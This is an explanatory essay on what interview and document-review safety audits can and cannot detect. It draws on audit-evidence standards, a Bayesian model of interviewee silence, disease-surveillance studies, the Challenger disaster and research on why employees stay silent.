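# What audits based on interviews and documents can and cannot reveal about unsafe practice in organisations

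## What is an interview and document-review audit, and what can it be asked to find?

An interview and document-review audit examines an organisation mainly through what its staff tell the auditor and what its own records contain. Regulators, certification bodies and company boards rely on such audits to judge how safely people work in factories, hospitals and power stations, and lately in companies that develop artificial intelligence. A small invented case illustrates a weakness of the method.

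A chemical plant has a gas detector in its pump room. Before every shift, a technician is supposed to release test gas at the detector, wait for the alarm, and initial a log. An auditor interviews six technicians, who all say they always do the test, and she finds initials for every shift in a year of the log. But the technicians gave up the test long ago, because it stops the pumps for ten minutes, and they fill in the log on Fridays. The interviews agree with each other and with the log, so the auditor reports that the test is being done. She has missed an unsafe practice, which is a way of working that creates a serious risk of harm, whether or not a written rule forbids it.

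### Audits, inspections and investigations

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards federation ISO, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process. The auditor gathers objective evidence and compares it with a set of requirements, the audit criteria, to see how far the organisation under audit (the auditee) meets them. The criteria can be laws, contracts, industry standards or the auditee's own procedures, and the findings depend on which of these the auditor uses. ISO sorts audits by who conducts them: the organisation itself (first party), a customer or other interested outsider (second party), or an independent certifier or public authority (third party).

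In everyday safety work, an inspection is narrower than an audit. The inspector checks the state of a thing or place on a given day, such as whether the detector sounds when gas reaches it. (Accountants use the word differently, as explained below.) An investigation starts from a particular event or accusation and works back to what happened. The accusation often comes from a whistleblower, a current or former insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Investigators have different powers and purposes from auditors, but many also end up working from interview notes and company records, and then they face the same difficulty as the auditor at the plant.

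Clients often want a judgement on safety culture too, meaning the shared habits and beliefs that decide how people in an organisation treat risk when safety competes with other aims. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety advisory group introduced the term in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident and devoted a report to the concept in 1991 (IAEA, 1998). The definition in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* requires that safety get due attention "as an overriding priority". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* defines it by a commitment to put safety "over competing goals". On either definition, people can see an organisation's safety culture when safety requires giving something up, such as ten minutes of pumping.

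Safety culture is hard to audit. The NRC tells the companies it regulates that its policy statement is not a regulation and that they must work out for themselves how to apply it, so an auditor has no firm requirement to compare the evidence with. The IAEA also explains in a leaflet that behaviour is only the visible part of a culture. An investigator has to infer the shared assumptions underneath from what people do and say.

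### How such an audit runs

The auditor and the client first agree on the audit's criteria and its scope, which is the sites, departments, activities and period it covers. The client may be a regulator or a customer, but in an internal audit it can be the auditee itself, in which case the people being audited help decide what the audit examines.

The auditor then asks for procedures, training records, logs, incident reports and minutes of meetings, and reads them before the visit and again during it. She can only ask for documents she knows or guesses exist, and some may no longer be available. In financial auditing, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish regulator's edition of the international standard ISA 500, warns that electronic data may be impossible to recover after a time, so the auditor may have to ask the company to keep it.

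The auditee often proposes the list of interviewees, since it knows who works where and who is on shift. The choice affects how reliable the answers are. ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, part of the Kenyan accountancy institute's audit manual, treats internal evidence as more reliable if it comes from a reliable senior official, from an employee with no financial interest in the company, or from several different people. The preference for senior officials looks doubtful for questions about daily practice, since a night-shift technician has probably seen the pump room at six in the morning far more recently than the plant manager has.

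In the interviews, the auditor asks people to describe their work and takes notes. Anything she hears but does not check independently is a representation, meaning that it rests on the word of the auditee or its staff. She tries to corroborate representations by cross-checking, which means comparing the interviews with one another and with the records. She works from samples because her time and budget are limited, and according to the 2018 edition of the ISO guidelines, the confidence a reader can place in her conclusions depends on how well she chose the samples.

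The auditee commonly sees the findings before the report goes out, at a closing meeting or in draft, and can correct errors of fact. This is fair and improves accuracy, but it also gives the auditee a chance to persuade the auditor to soften a finding. It therefore matters that, under the 2018 guidelines, auditors were asked to report any serious obstacles they met and any unresolved disagreements with the auditee. The final report lists where the organisation does and does not conform to the criteria, and the auditor may return later to check whether the organisation has fixed the problems.

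### Four questions that people run together

"Is the gas test in place?" can mean at least four things, and the two kinds of evidence bear on them very unequally.

| Question | What interviews supply | What documents supply |
|---|---|---|
| Does a rule exist? | Unwritten rules, as staff remember them | The written rule itself |
| Do staff know the rule? | Their knowledge, which the auditor can test on the spot | Training records, which show attendance |
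| Do staff follow the rule? | Their account of their own conduct | Entries that the same staff made |
| Is the resulting work safe? | Opinions and worries | Past measurements and incident reports, if someone made them |

Documents show directly whether a written rule exists, and interviews show almost conclusively whether staff know it. A technician who can explain the gas test step by step, with reasons, knows it even if a manager coached him the day before. Both kinds of evidence are indirect for the other two questions.

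People who know a procedure fail to follow it more often than an outsider might expect. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Safety culture* describes workplaces where people at various levels know that colleagues are not following a procedure but say nothing, because it has always been that way or because raising it would be unwelcome and unlikely to change anything. An auditor at such a workplace finds a good rule and staff who know it. If she then writes that the rule is "well embedded", she is making a claim about what staff do using only evidence of what they know.

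Work can follow the procedure and still be unsafe. Suppose the technicians did the test faithfully, but the procedure called for the wrong gas. An audit against the plant's own procedure would find full conformity, even though the detector was useless. ISO defines an audit as measuring an organisation against criteria, so a danger that no criterion covers is not a nonconformity. A good auditor may still mention it, since ISO allows for findings that lead to risks being identified, but she would need to know something about gas detectors to recognise this one.

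### Kinds of evidence, and why asking is not enough

Financial auditors have thought longest about what counts as evidence when the people who supply it have an interest in the result. Listed companies in the United States come under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the audit-evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Its counterpart elsewhere is ISA 500. Both contain nearly the same list of procedures:

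- Inquiry is asking knowledgeable people, inside or outside the company.
- Inspection is examining records or physical assets.
- Observation is watching other people carry out a procedure.
- Re-performance is carrying out the company's procedure oneself.
- Confirmation is a written reply that comes straight from a third party to the auditor.
- Recalculation is checking the arithmetic.
- Analytical procedures test whether figures that ought to be related really are.

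The auditor at the plant used inquiry and inspection, and neither turned up a problem. Observation might not have helped her, because the technician does the test when an auditor is in the room. Both standards include a warning that people may act differently when watched, and that observation covers only the moment of watching. Re-performance would have shown whether the detector works today, but not whether anyone tested it last March.

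Confirmation from the supplier would have caught the problem. Three shifts a day make 1,095 tests a year, so if one cylinder of test gas is enough for 100 tests, the plant needed eleven cylinders. The supplier would have told the auditor that it sold the plant two. Unless the plant had a large stock left over from earlier years, most of the initials in the log are false. The supplier's reply would have been direct evidence, which means something the auditor observes, measures, re-runs or obtains from a source the auditee does not control. The evidence would have been weaker if the plant had handed over the supplier's invoices instead. The PCAOB requires an auditor who receives electronic documents in this way to understand where they came from and to test either whether the company altered them or whether its controls over them work.

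The PCAOB standard holds that questioning company personnel is not, by itself, sufficient to support a conclusion about whether a control is effective. ISA 500, in the edition from IAASA, adds that inquiry may produce evidence that something is wrong, but inquiry alone ordinarily cannot give sufficient evidence that nothing is wrong or that a control works. An admission is therefore more informative than a denial. If one technician had told the auditor that nobody does the test, she would have learned much more than she did from six assurances that all was well, because people seldom invent such things against themselves.

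Interviewing sixty technicians instead of six would add little if they all skip the test. In the PCAOB's view, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality. The Kenyan manual's preference for several interviewees seems to conflict with this, but the two are compatible if the extra interviewees have separate knowledge and separate reasons to speak.

The log and the interviews come from the same people, so the log does not corroborate what they say, even though it is a different kind of evidence. Corroboration has to come from a source that does not depend on the first. If a technician initials a box and later tells an auditor that he did the test, both pieces of evidence depend on his word. IAASA's edition of ISA 500 includes the generalisation that documents are more reliable than oral statements, but the PCAOB's list of such generalisations does not. The Center for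 Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, told its members in an alert that checking that someone signed off a review gives little or no evidence, by itself, that the control works. The auditor also has to look at what the reviewer did.

Two further rules are worth applying outside accountancy. When evidence from different sources conflicts, both standards require the auditor to do whatever extra work is needed to resolve the conflict; she may not simply accept what most of the sources say. Under ISA 500, a refusal can also be evidence, such as when managers decline to put a statement in writing.

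These standards govern audits of financial statements, so they don't bind safety auditors, but their reasoning also applies to safety audits because it doesn't depend on the subject being money. ISA 500 is being revised. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published in August 2026, proposes a new definition of audit evidence and stricter requirements for judging its reliability. Comments are open until 15 December 2026, and the IAASB aims to finish the revisions in the last quarter of 2027.

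### "We found no problem" and "there is no problem"

Accountants describe how much confidence a clean report justifies using terms from a standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts, which can include safety. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of that standard, centres on engagement risk, which is the risk that the practitioner gives a clean conclusion about information that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, she must reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, she does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still add to readers' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential". That minimum is low, so the confidence that limited assurance provides can vary widely. The new international standard for sustainability reports uses the same two levels, according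 to ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), while a proposal for audits of AI developers has four, called AI Assurance Levels.

A reader can tell reasonable assurance from limited assurance by the wording. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) gives samples in *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*. A practitioner who gives reasonable assurance states that "in our opinion" the company's claim is reasonably stated. One who gives limited assurance writes that, on the procedures performed, "nothing came to our attention" to indicate that the claim is materially wrong. Both levels leave some risk that the conclusion is mistaken.

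The best-known limited assurance engagement is the review of a listed company's half-year accounts, which consists mostly of questioning management and comparing figures. Although an interview and document-review audit uses similar methods, this doesn't show that it is good enough for limited assurance. The ICAEW explains that so little work suffices for half-year accounts because the same auditor has already done a full audit, has recently tested the company's controls, and is looking at double-entry books, in which errors tend to show up somewhere else. Outside finance, the subject is often less well defined and the records may amount to one person's spreadsheet. A safety auditor on a first visit has no earlier full audit to rely on, so she depends entirely on her interviews.

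An auditor who writes "We found no evidence of a problem" is describing her search. To honestly write "We found evidence that there is no problem", which is a claim about the plant, she needs to have made a check that would probably have come out differently if the problem existed. How much she can conclude from interviews that reveal no problem depends on the detection probability, the chance that an audit finds a problem that is there. At the plant, the interviews and the log would have looked the same whether or not the technicians did the test, but the supplier's answer would have been eleven cylinders in one case and two in the other.

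## How much does it tell us when nobody interviewed reports a problem?

When thirty people tell an auditor that they know of no unsafe practice, the strength of that evidence depends on how many of them would have known about one and how many would have told the auditor. Similarly, historians treat a chronicler's silence about a battle as evidence that it didn't happen only if he would have heard of it and thought it worth recording. A simple model quantifies these two conditions.

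Suppose a chemical plant has 400 staff, and the night crew in the maintenance department switches off a pressure alarm because it keeps interrupting their work. Twenty people know, all of them in maintenance. An auditor picks staff at random from the whole plant and asks each one in private about unsafe practices. The model has three symbols, and the values given to them here are only illustrative:

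- k is the share of the people she might interview who know of the problem. Here it is 20 out of 400, or 5%.
- d is the probability that a person who knows would disclose the problem when asked, say 20%.
- n is the number of interviews, say 30.

An interviewee discloses the problem only if he knows about it and is willing to talk, which has probability kd, or 1%. He therefore stays silent with probability 1 − kd, or 99%. If the interviews are independent, meaning that one person's answer doesn't change the odds for anyone else's, the probability that all n people stay silent is

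(1 − kd)ⁿ

With these values, the probability that the auditor hears nothing about the alarm is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% probability of detection.

### From silence to a probability

The 74% is the probability that everyone stays silent if the problem exists. A reader of the audit report wants to know how probable the problem is, given that everyone stayed silent. Bayes' rule gives the answer, but it requires a prior probability, which is how likely the problem seemed before the interviews. Suppose that was 20%, and that nobody ever reports a problem that doesn't exist.

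Among 1,000 plants like this one, 200 would have the problem, and at 148 of those (74%) none of the thirty interviewees would report it. At the other 800 there would be nothing to report. Nobody would therefore report the problem at 948 plants, of which 148 (15.6%) would have it. Thirty interviews without a complaint lower the auditor's estimate of the chance that the plant has the problem from 20% to about 16%.

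If p is the prior probability that a problem exists and s is the probability that no interviewee reports it when it does exist, the probability that it exists given that none reported it is ps / (ps + 1 − p).

Bayes' rule can also be written in terms of odds, which is often easier to use. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the problem exists divided by its probability if the problem does not. For the thirty silent interviews, this is 0.74 divided by 1. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 (one to four) by 0.74 gives new odds of 0.185, which is again a probability of 15.6%. Evidence with a ratio close to 1 barely changes the odds. Each silent interview has a ratio of 0.99, and the ratios of independent interviews multiply. A single disclosure would prove that the problem exists in this model, because disclosures never happen at a plant without it. The model is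 therefore an extreme version of the accountants' rule that inquiry can reveal a fault but can seldom rule one out.

### Changing one thing at a time

| What the auditor does or finds | k | d | n | Probability of silence if the problem exists | Probability of the problem after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 20% | 30 | 74% | 15.6% |
| Twice as many interviews | 5% | 20% | 60 | 55% | 12.0% |
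| Staff feel freer to speak | 5% | 60% | 30 | 40% | 9.1% |
| Interviews only in maintenance | 50% | 20% | 30 | 4% | 1.0% |
| The same, with a 50% chance that the team has been silenced together | 50% | 20% | 30 | 52% | 11.5% |

The fourth row assumes that the maintenance department has 40 people, so half of them would know about the problem. The auditor does the same number of interviews with equally reluctant people, and the probability of the problem falls to 1% instead of 16%.

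Mathematically, the number of interviews, n, matters about as much as the other two quantities, and tripling it would help the auditor almost exactly as much as tripling d. But she can rarely triple the number of interviews. To have a 95% chance of hearing about the alarm, she would need 299 interviews if she chose people from across the plant, but only 29 if she chose them from maintenance. If management draws up the list of interviewees and leaves out maintenance, k is zero, and she will learn nothing about the alarm however many interviews she does.

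Veterinarians use the same formula to show that a country is free of a disease. *Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) applied it to a fox tapeworm that can kill people and that nobody had ever found in Sweden, Finland or mainland Norway. The share of animals infected replaces k, and the sensitivity of the test replaces d. Between 2000 and 2009, Swedish inspectors examined about 88,000 pigs and 207,000 wild boars. By the study's estimate, examining the pigs gave less than a 1% chance of detecting the parasite in any one year, and examining the boars never gave more than about 3%. Fewer than 3,000 foxes accounted for most of Sweden's chance of detecting it, because foxes are the animals that would have carried the worm.

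The study also shows the effect of d. In some years, people without specialist training dissected 1,000 Swedish rodents, which gave about a 20% chance of finding the parasite. Wahlström and colleagues calculated that experts examining the same number would have had an 88% chance.

### How low can d be?

An experiment at two Bangladeshi garment factories suggests that the 20% in the starting case is not unreasonably low. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about harassment by their direct supervisors. They asked some workers directly. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so nobody who saw a complaint could tell whether the worker had really made it. The researchers could still estimate the true rate of complaints because they knew how many the survey had added.

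When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, compared with 5.7% under the protected method. The figures were 1.8% and 7.7% for sexual harassment, and 9.9% and 13.5% for threatening behaviour. If the protected method revealed every case, direct questions revealed about 27% of the physical harassment, 23% of the sexual harassment and 73% of the threats. Some workers probably kept quiet even with the protection, so the real shares are probably lower. Harassment by one's own boss differs from a disabled alarm, so these percentages don't carry over directly to a safety audit. Still, direct questions missed the largest share of the most serious behaviour, which is discouraging.

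Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on more than 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies, puts the share of witnesses to misconduct who don't report it higher, at half. That figure concerns ordinary reporting rather than answers to an auditor. It presumably counts only people who were willing to tell a survey that they had seen misconduct, and they may be more forthcoming than the rest.

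### When interviewees share a reason for silence

In the last row of the table, the interviewees' answers are no longer independent. Suppose that, if the alarm problem exists, there is a 50% chance that the head of maintenance has told the whole department what to say, and that everyone obeys. Silence is then certain in half the cases and has a 4% probability in the other half, so its overall probability is 52%. If nobody reports the problem, the probability that it exists is now 11.5% instead of 1%.

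Interviewing more people in maintenance would hardly help. However many the auditor talks to, the probability of a problem can't fall below 11.1%, because in half of the cases the staff have been coached and none of them will report it. Even with a 10% chance of coaching, the probability would be 3.3%, more than three times the figure for independent interviews.

Agreement among witnesses normally deserves some trust, so it is easy to overlook that a single cause could have made all of them wrong at once. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, shows that witnesses who agree make each other more believable. That is reasonable when each witness has his own chance of being wrong, but not when such a shared cause is possible.

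Agreement can even be evidence against the claim people agree on. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) modelled police line-ups in which successive witnesses all pick the same suspect. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also included a small chance that the line-up is badly run, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If this happens in 1% of line-ups, and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. The probability begins to fall after the third witness, because a long run of identical answers is more typical of a bad line-up than of fallible people answering honestly. Gunn and colleagues find the same logic in an ancient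 Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to condemn him.

In the model of the plant, more silence never raises the probability of the problem, because everyone at a plant without the problem is silent too. This changes if the auditor also asks about small complaints. Suppose an uncoached employee mentions a minor fault 20% of the time, and a coached one never does. Thirty uncoached employees would all report no faults in only about one audit in 800. If managers coach staff at half of the plants with the problem and at a tenth of those without it, thirty interviews without a single complaint raise the probability of the problem from 20% to 55%.

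Interviewees' silence can have a shared cause without a conspiracy. The auditor may not know how freely people speak at this plant. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) likewise treats the reliability of witnesses as unknown, with every value equally likely at the outset. In the maintenance department, if the auditor knew that d was exactly 50%, thirty interviews in which nobody reported the problem would leave about a 1 in 22,000 chance that it exists. If d could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%, its average would still be 50%, but the chance would be about 1 in 63. The chance is higher because d may be close to zero, in which case it is close to zero for all thirty people.

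### What the model leaves out

This calculation's most serious omission is false reports. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that any given interviewee reports an alarm problem when there isn't one, through a misunderstanding or a grudge. In the starting case, there would then be a 74% chance that all thirty people report no problem, whether or not one exists. The likelihood ratio would be exactly 1, so their silence would not be evidence either way. The tapeworm study avoids this difficulty by assuming that further tests eliminate every false positive. An auditor can similarly check each report before counting it, although a claim about what happened on a night shift last winter is harder to check than a suspected tapeworm infection.

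The model also treats every answer as either a disclosure or silence. In practice, people hesitate, change the subject, or suggest that the auditor talk to someone on the night shift. Such hints are weak evidence, but they may be more informative than a flat denial. A good interviewer follows them up by asking a more specific question or finding the person mentioned, which in effect raises d and k. A skilled audit can therefore do better than the formula suggests, at least where nobody has prepared the staff for the interviews.

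The values of k and d are also hard to know. The auditor can't count how many people know of a problem when she doesn't know whether it exists. The tapeworm study had to assume what share of foxes the parasite would infect if it were present, and the result depended heavily on that assumption. The probability that Sweden was free of the parasite at the end of 2009 was 99% if that share was 1%, but 54% if it was 0.05%.

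Then, in 2010, a hunter shot an infected fox on Sweden's west coast. *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* (Miller, Olsson and colleagues, 2016) reports that a national survey afterwards found the parasite in 3 of 2,985 foxes, about 0.1%, a tenth of the share in the main calculation. This shows that the parasite could persist at a level the earlier searches might well have missed, though it doesn't prove that the parasite was already there in 2009. It was also very unevenly spread. Miller and colleagues collected fox droppings from fields where the rodents that carry the parasite were likely to live, and 41 of 714 samples were positive, 13 of them from a single site. Knowledge of an unsafe practice may be just as concentrated, with one crew knowing all about it and people in the next building having no idea.

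European rules on the tapeworm fix the unknown share in advance. Rusinà and Zancanaro (2026), in *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026*, explain that a country that wants to keep its special protections must run a search that would find the parasite with 95% confidence if it infected 1% of the host animals. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* reverses the calculation for a disease of deer, working out how common the disease would have to be for the search to find it. By the same method, with thirty interviews and d at 20%, about 48% of the people in the pool would have to know of a problem for the auditor to have a 95% chance of hearing about it. Even if all of them would speak up when asked, the figure would be about 10%, twice the share of staff who know about the alarm.

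## Why do employees deny problems that exist?

Sometimes employees deny a problem because there isn't one. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, 800 of the 1,000 imaginary plants had no problem, so most of the employees who denied one were right. An outsider can also mistake a normal practice for a violation because she doesn't understand how insiders talk about their work.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber-like O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. A presidential commission concluded that managers at NASA, the US space agency, had broken the agency's own rules to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan took up the case as an example of misconduct. As she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), in the thirteenth month of the project she checked three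 of the most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules each time.

The word "waive" caused part of the confusion. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager then waived it before each of the year's remaining flights. Members of the commission thought he had ignored it. But at NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after that review. A manager who told the commission that he had broken no rule by waiving the constraint was telling the truth.

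The shuttle was unsafe even though the denial was true, so an auditor has to ask exactly what a person is denying, as well as whether to believe them.

### Ignorance

Most people in a large organisation see only a small part of its work. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) uses the term "structural secrecy" for how specialisation, hierarchy and distance keep groups from seeing what the others do, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Several employees can each do something legitimate without knowing that their actions add up to a violation.

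At the chemical plant with the neglected gas detector, a purchasing clerk might know that the plant bought two cylinders of test gas last year, but not how many the tests should have used. If the auditor asks him about unsafe practices, he will honestly say that he doesn't know of any.

Senior people can be badly informed too. Before each shuttle flight, engineers presented their risk assessments at a series of increasingly senior reviews. At the lowest level, according to Vaughan, they brought thick packages of charts and argued for whole days. By the top level, they presented two pages in ten minutes. External safety regulators inspected only occasionally and didn't hear about a problem unless NASA's engineers had classed it as serious. An auditor who mainly interviews executives depends on the same filtered information.

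The auditor will probably notice that these interviewees are confident about policy, vague about details, and quick to refer her to someone else. She can overcome this kind of ignorance with further interviews, by following the referrals or by combining facts that nobody at the plant has connected. For example, the clerk can tell her about the two cylinders, and a technician can tell her how long one should last.

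Sometimes, though, nobody has the relevant knowledge. The night before the Challenger launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers argued that cold weather might stop the O-rings from sealing, but couldn't prove it. After the disaster, two of the commission's investigators, neither an engineer, compared temperature with booster damage across all the earlier launches. Vaughan considers the correlation they found conclusive. The engineers had the data but had never made this comparison, so an auditor could have interviewed every one of them without learning of the correlation.

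### Normalisation of deviance

The engineers did know about the damage to the O-rings. Vaughan's explanation for why they kept approving launches is the "normalisation of deviance", in which a group gradually comes to accept as normal something that it would once have treated as a warning. The engineers had originally predicted no such damage. When it appeared, they and their managers went through a sequence of five steps, which they repeated over the years:

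1. They found damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of possible danger.
2. They officially acknowledged the danger.
3. They reviewed the evidence, using tests and calculations.
4. They officially classed the risk as acceptable.
5. NASA launched the next shuttle.

After a successful flight, the decision became a precedent. The engineers then compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted, rather than with the original prediction that there would be none. The amount of damage they considered acceptable could therefore grow substantially without anyone deciding to allow a large increase.

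The pattern of damage made this easier. Most flights had no damage, and when some occurred, the engineers usually found a local cause and fixed it. Several good flights would follow, suggesting the fix had worked. By the time damage became frequent, people were used to it. Vaughan adds that following every procedure reassured the engineers that their conclusions were right.

Even the strongest warnings in the files seemed less alarming to insiders than to the commission. In 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster company, wrote a memo warning of "catastrophe", which was NASA's official term for a category of failure that covered more than 700 shuttle parts. Vaughan found that Boisjoly himself had agreed, until the night before the launch, that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

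An auditor visiting in 1985 would probably have found these people frank. They would have told her about the damage, shown her the charts and explained why they believed it was safe to fly. Further interviews would have produced the same explanation. To see the problem, she would have needed enough engineering knowledge to compare the damage with the original design and judge the difference herself.

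*The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998), a hostile review of Vaughan's book, rejects her conclusion that the disaster was a mistake and not misconduct. Allinson argues that the word "mistake" hides the decision-makers' responsibility. Vaughan herself reports that top officials deliberately weakened NASA's internal safety system, and Allinson doubts that anyone can call this a routine part of organisational life. He also denies that the launch decision was routine, since engineers who knew the O-rings well were objecting to it that night.

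Allinson also objects to the engineering argument made by defenders of the O-rings, who claimed a safety margin of three because the erosion had gone only a third of the way to failure. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, who compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. Nobody designed the beam to crack, so the crack means the design has failed, and the remaining two-thirds are not a margin. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, or about one loss in 270 years of daily flights. Feynman estimated it at 1 in 100, based on past performance.

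Feynman's argument shows that the engineers had poor grounds for their confidence, but they may still have been sincere. Allinson's point about the safety system is a stronger objection to Vaughan's account, because it suggests that some senior officials knew they were trading safety for other things, though it applies less well to the engineers who assessed the boosters. His point about the night before the launch also limits her account, since engineers who had accepted the damage for years objected to launching because of the cold forecast. An auditor who interviewed these engineers in the summer and again in January might have heard different answers.

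Vaughan's argument that they were sincere also relies on interviews and documents. People who speak after a disaster have an interest in seeming sincere, but she could compare what they said with charts they had made years earlier. Few auditors have as much material or time as she had. She drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA records and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and she finished her book almost ten years after the accident.

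### Fear and futility

Other employees know perfectly well that something is wrong and don't want to be the one who reports it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees, whom they recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. Of these, 34 (85%) had at some time felt unable to raise an issue with their superiors even though they thought it important. The researchers asked them why:

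| Reason for not speaking up | Share of the 40 who gave it |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker, tattletale or complainer | 30% |
| It would damage a relationship | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| They might lose their job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| It would upset or harm someone else | 20% |

Respondents could give several reasons, and many also mentioned their own inexperience or an unreceptive organisation, but fear of punishment comes only fourth in the table. An auditor who promises that nobody will suffer for talking to her addresses a worry that fewer than a quarter of these people mentioned. Her promise does not help someone who thinks reporting a problem is pointless, or who has to share a control room with the colleague he reported.

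Of the 34, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Because such silences are not independent, each additional employee who doesn't mention a problem adds little evidence that none exists.

The sample was small, fairly young and made up of volunteers, so the percentages are rough. The study also concerned silence towards bosses, which may differ from silence towards auditors. In fact, respondents told the researchers, within 45 minutes and on a promise of confidentiality, about things they had never told their bosses. This is encouraging for auditors, but auditors usually send the employer a list of findings, which the researchers weren't going to do, and at a small site the manager may be able to guess who talked.

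Silence is also different from denial. An employee can keep a worry from his boss for years without saying anything false. If an auditor asks him about it directly, he has to disclose it, refuse to answer, or lie. The study doesn't show how many of the 34 would have lied.

*Sounds of Silence*, a short version of a paper Morrison and Milliken published in 2000, traces the spread of silence in a workplace to managers who fear criticism from employees and regard agreement as a sign of health. Employees notice how these managers react to bad news and discuss it with each other, and they may come to exaggerate the danger of speaking up. If a technician criticises a policy and then misses a promotion for an unrelated reason, his colleagues may decide that the company punishes critics and keep quiet, even if it doesn't. An auditor could therefore find no retaliation in the company's record and still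 be interviewing people who are afraid of it.

Later research by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan supports the idea that power matters. In a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, they found that people who feel they have little power relative to others at work are more likely to withhold concerns, according to a 2014 summary from NYU Stern. Auditors therefore have reason to be cautious when junior staff, who are often closest to the danger, raise no concerns.

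Frightened employees tend to give short, bland answers and may not mention even trivial faults. Those who think speaking up is futile may be more relaxed, and perhaps a little bored, especially if they told last year's auditor about the problem and nothing changed. More interviews of the same kind won't help much with either group. A different setting, such as a confidential survey or an off-site meeting, might help, and so might visible action on something staff have already reported.

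### Loyalty and financial interest

Loyalty can keep people quiet even when they have nothing to fear. One employee told Milliken and colleagues that she liked her boss and said, "He'll feel like I am snitching on him." Loyalty to an employer can also change what people believe. Vaughan draws on research about the engineering profession to argue that specialised engineers can't easily move to other firms, so they come to identify with their employer and adopt its view of what is reasonable.

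Money can give employees a reason to deny a problem. At the chemical plant, a full year of gas tests would stop the pumps for about 180 hours. If the technicians get a bonus for output, each of them loses money by admitting that the tests should be done. They may lie, or they may persuade themselves that the detector is reliable and the tests are a formality.

A NASA manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster whose parachute failed sank and was expensive to lose. The eroding O-rings, he said, "didn't have serious economic consequences". He doesn't seem to have been hiding anything; the parachutes looked more urgent to him because of the budget.

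The auditor can't observe loyalty directly, but she can ask to see how the company pays its staff and who owns shares in it. If everyone she interviews would lose money by admitting a problem, more interviews won't help. Former employees and outside contractors may have less at stake, though former employees may still own shares and contractors may want more work.

### Coaching, and other people in the room

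Managers can prepare staff for an audit honestly, by telling them what it covers and reminding them to bring their records, but they can also coach staff on what to say. If several people use the same unusual phrase or tell a story in the same order, this is weak evidence of coaching, because people who took the same training course may also use the same phrases. An auditor can learn more by asking interviewees whether anyone discussed the interview with them beforehand, and by asking about details that a script is unlikely to cover.

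If a manager sits in on the interview, the employee has to tell his boss whatever he tells the auditor, so every reason employees have for not telling their bosses about problems also applies to the interview. A company lawyer may seem more neutral, but she represents the company, and the employee may wrongly think she is there to protect him.

When superiors speak for their staff, listeners can miss that the staff disagree. This happened in the telephone conference on the night before the Challenger launch, which linked 34 people at three sites. The booster company's engineers first advised against launching. The company's representatives then left the line to confer in private, and its managers overruled the engineers. When they rejoined the call, they recommended a launch, and Vaughan reports that nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected. One engineer feared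 a catastrophe but said nothing during the conference, because under NASA's norms it was not his place to speak.

An auditor can often deal with such denials by insisting on private interviews. If managers have coached the whole department, she may learn more from people they didn't think to prepare, such as cleaners or a technician who has just changed jobs.

### Confidentiality agreements and legal privilege

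Some employees have signed agreements not to discuss certain matters with outsiders. Others have taken part in an internal investigation led by the company's lawyers, who told them to keep it confidential. The company may then claim legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client. Privilege generally covers what someone told the lawyer, not the underlying facts, so a technician who saw a valve leak doesn't make the leak privileged by describing it to a lawyer. But he may not know this and may decide it's safest not to mention the valve to anyone.

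If an employee tells an auditor "I can't discuss that", she learns that there is something he can't discuss. Recording this as a denial would be a mistake. But an employee who is unsure whether he may even mention the restriction may say that he has nothing to report, and the auditor can't tell from his interview whether he is withholding something or knows nothing.

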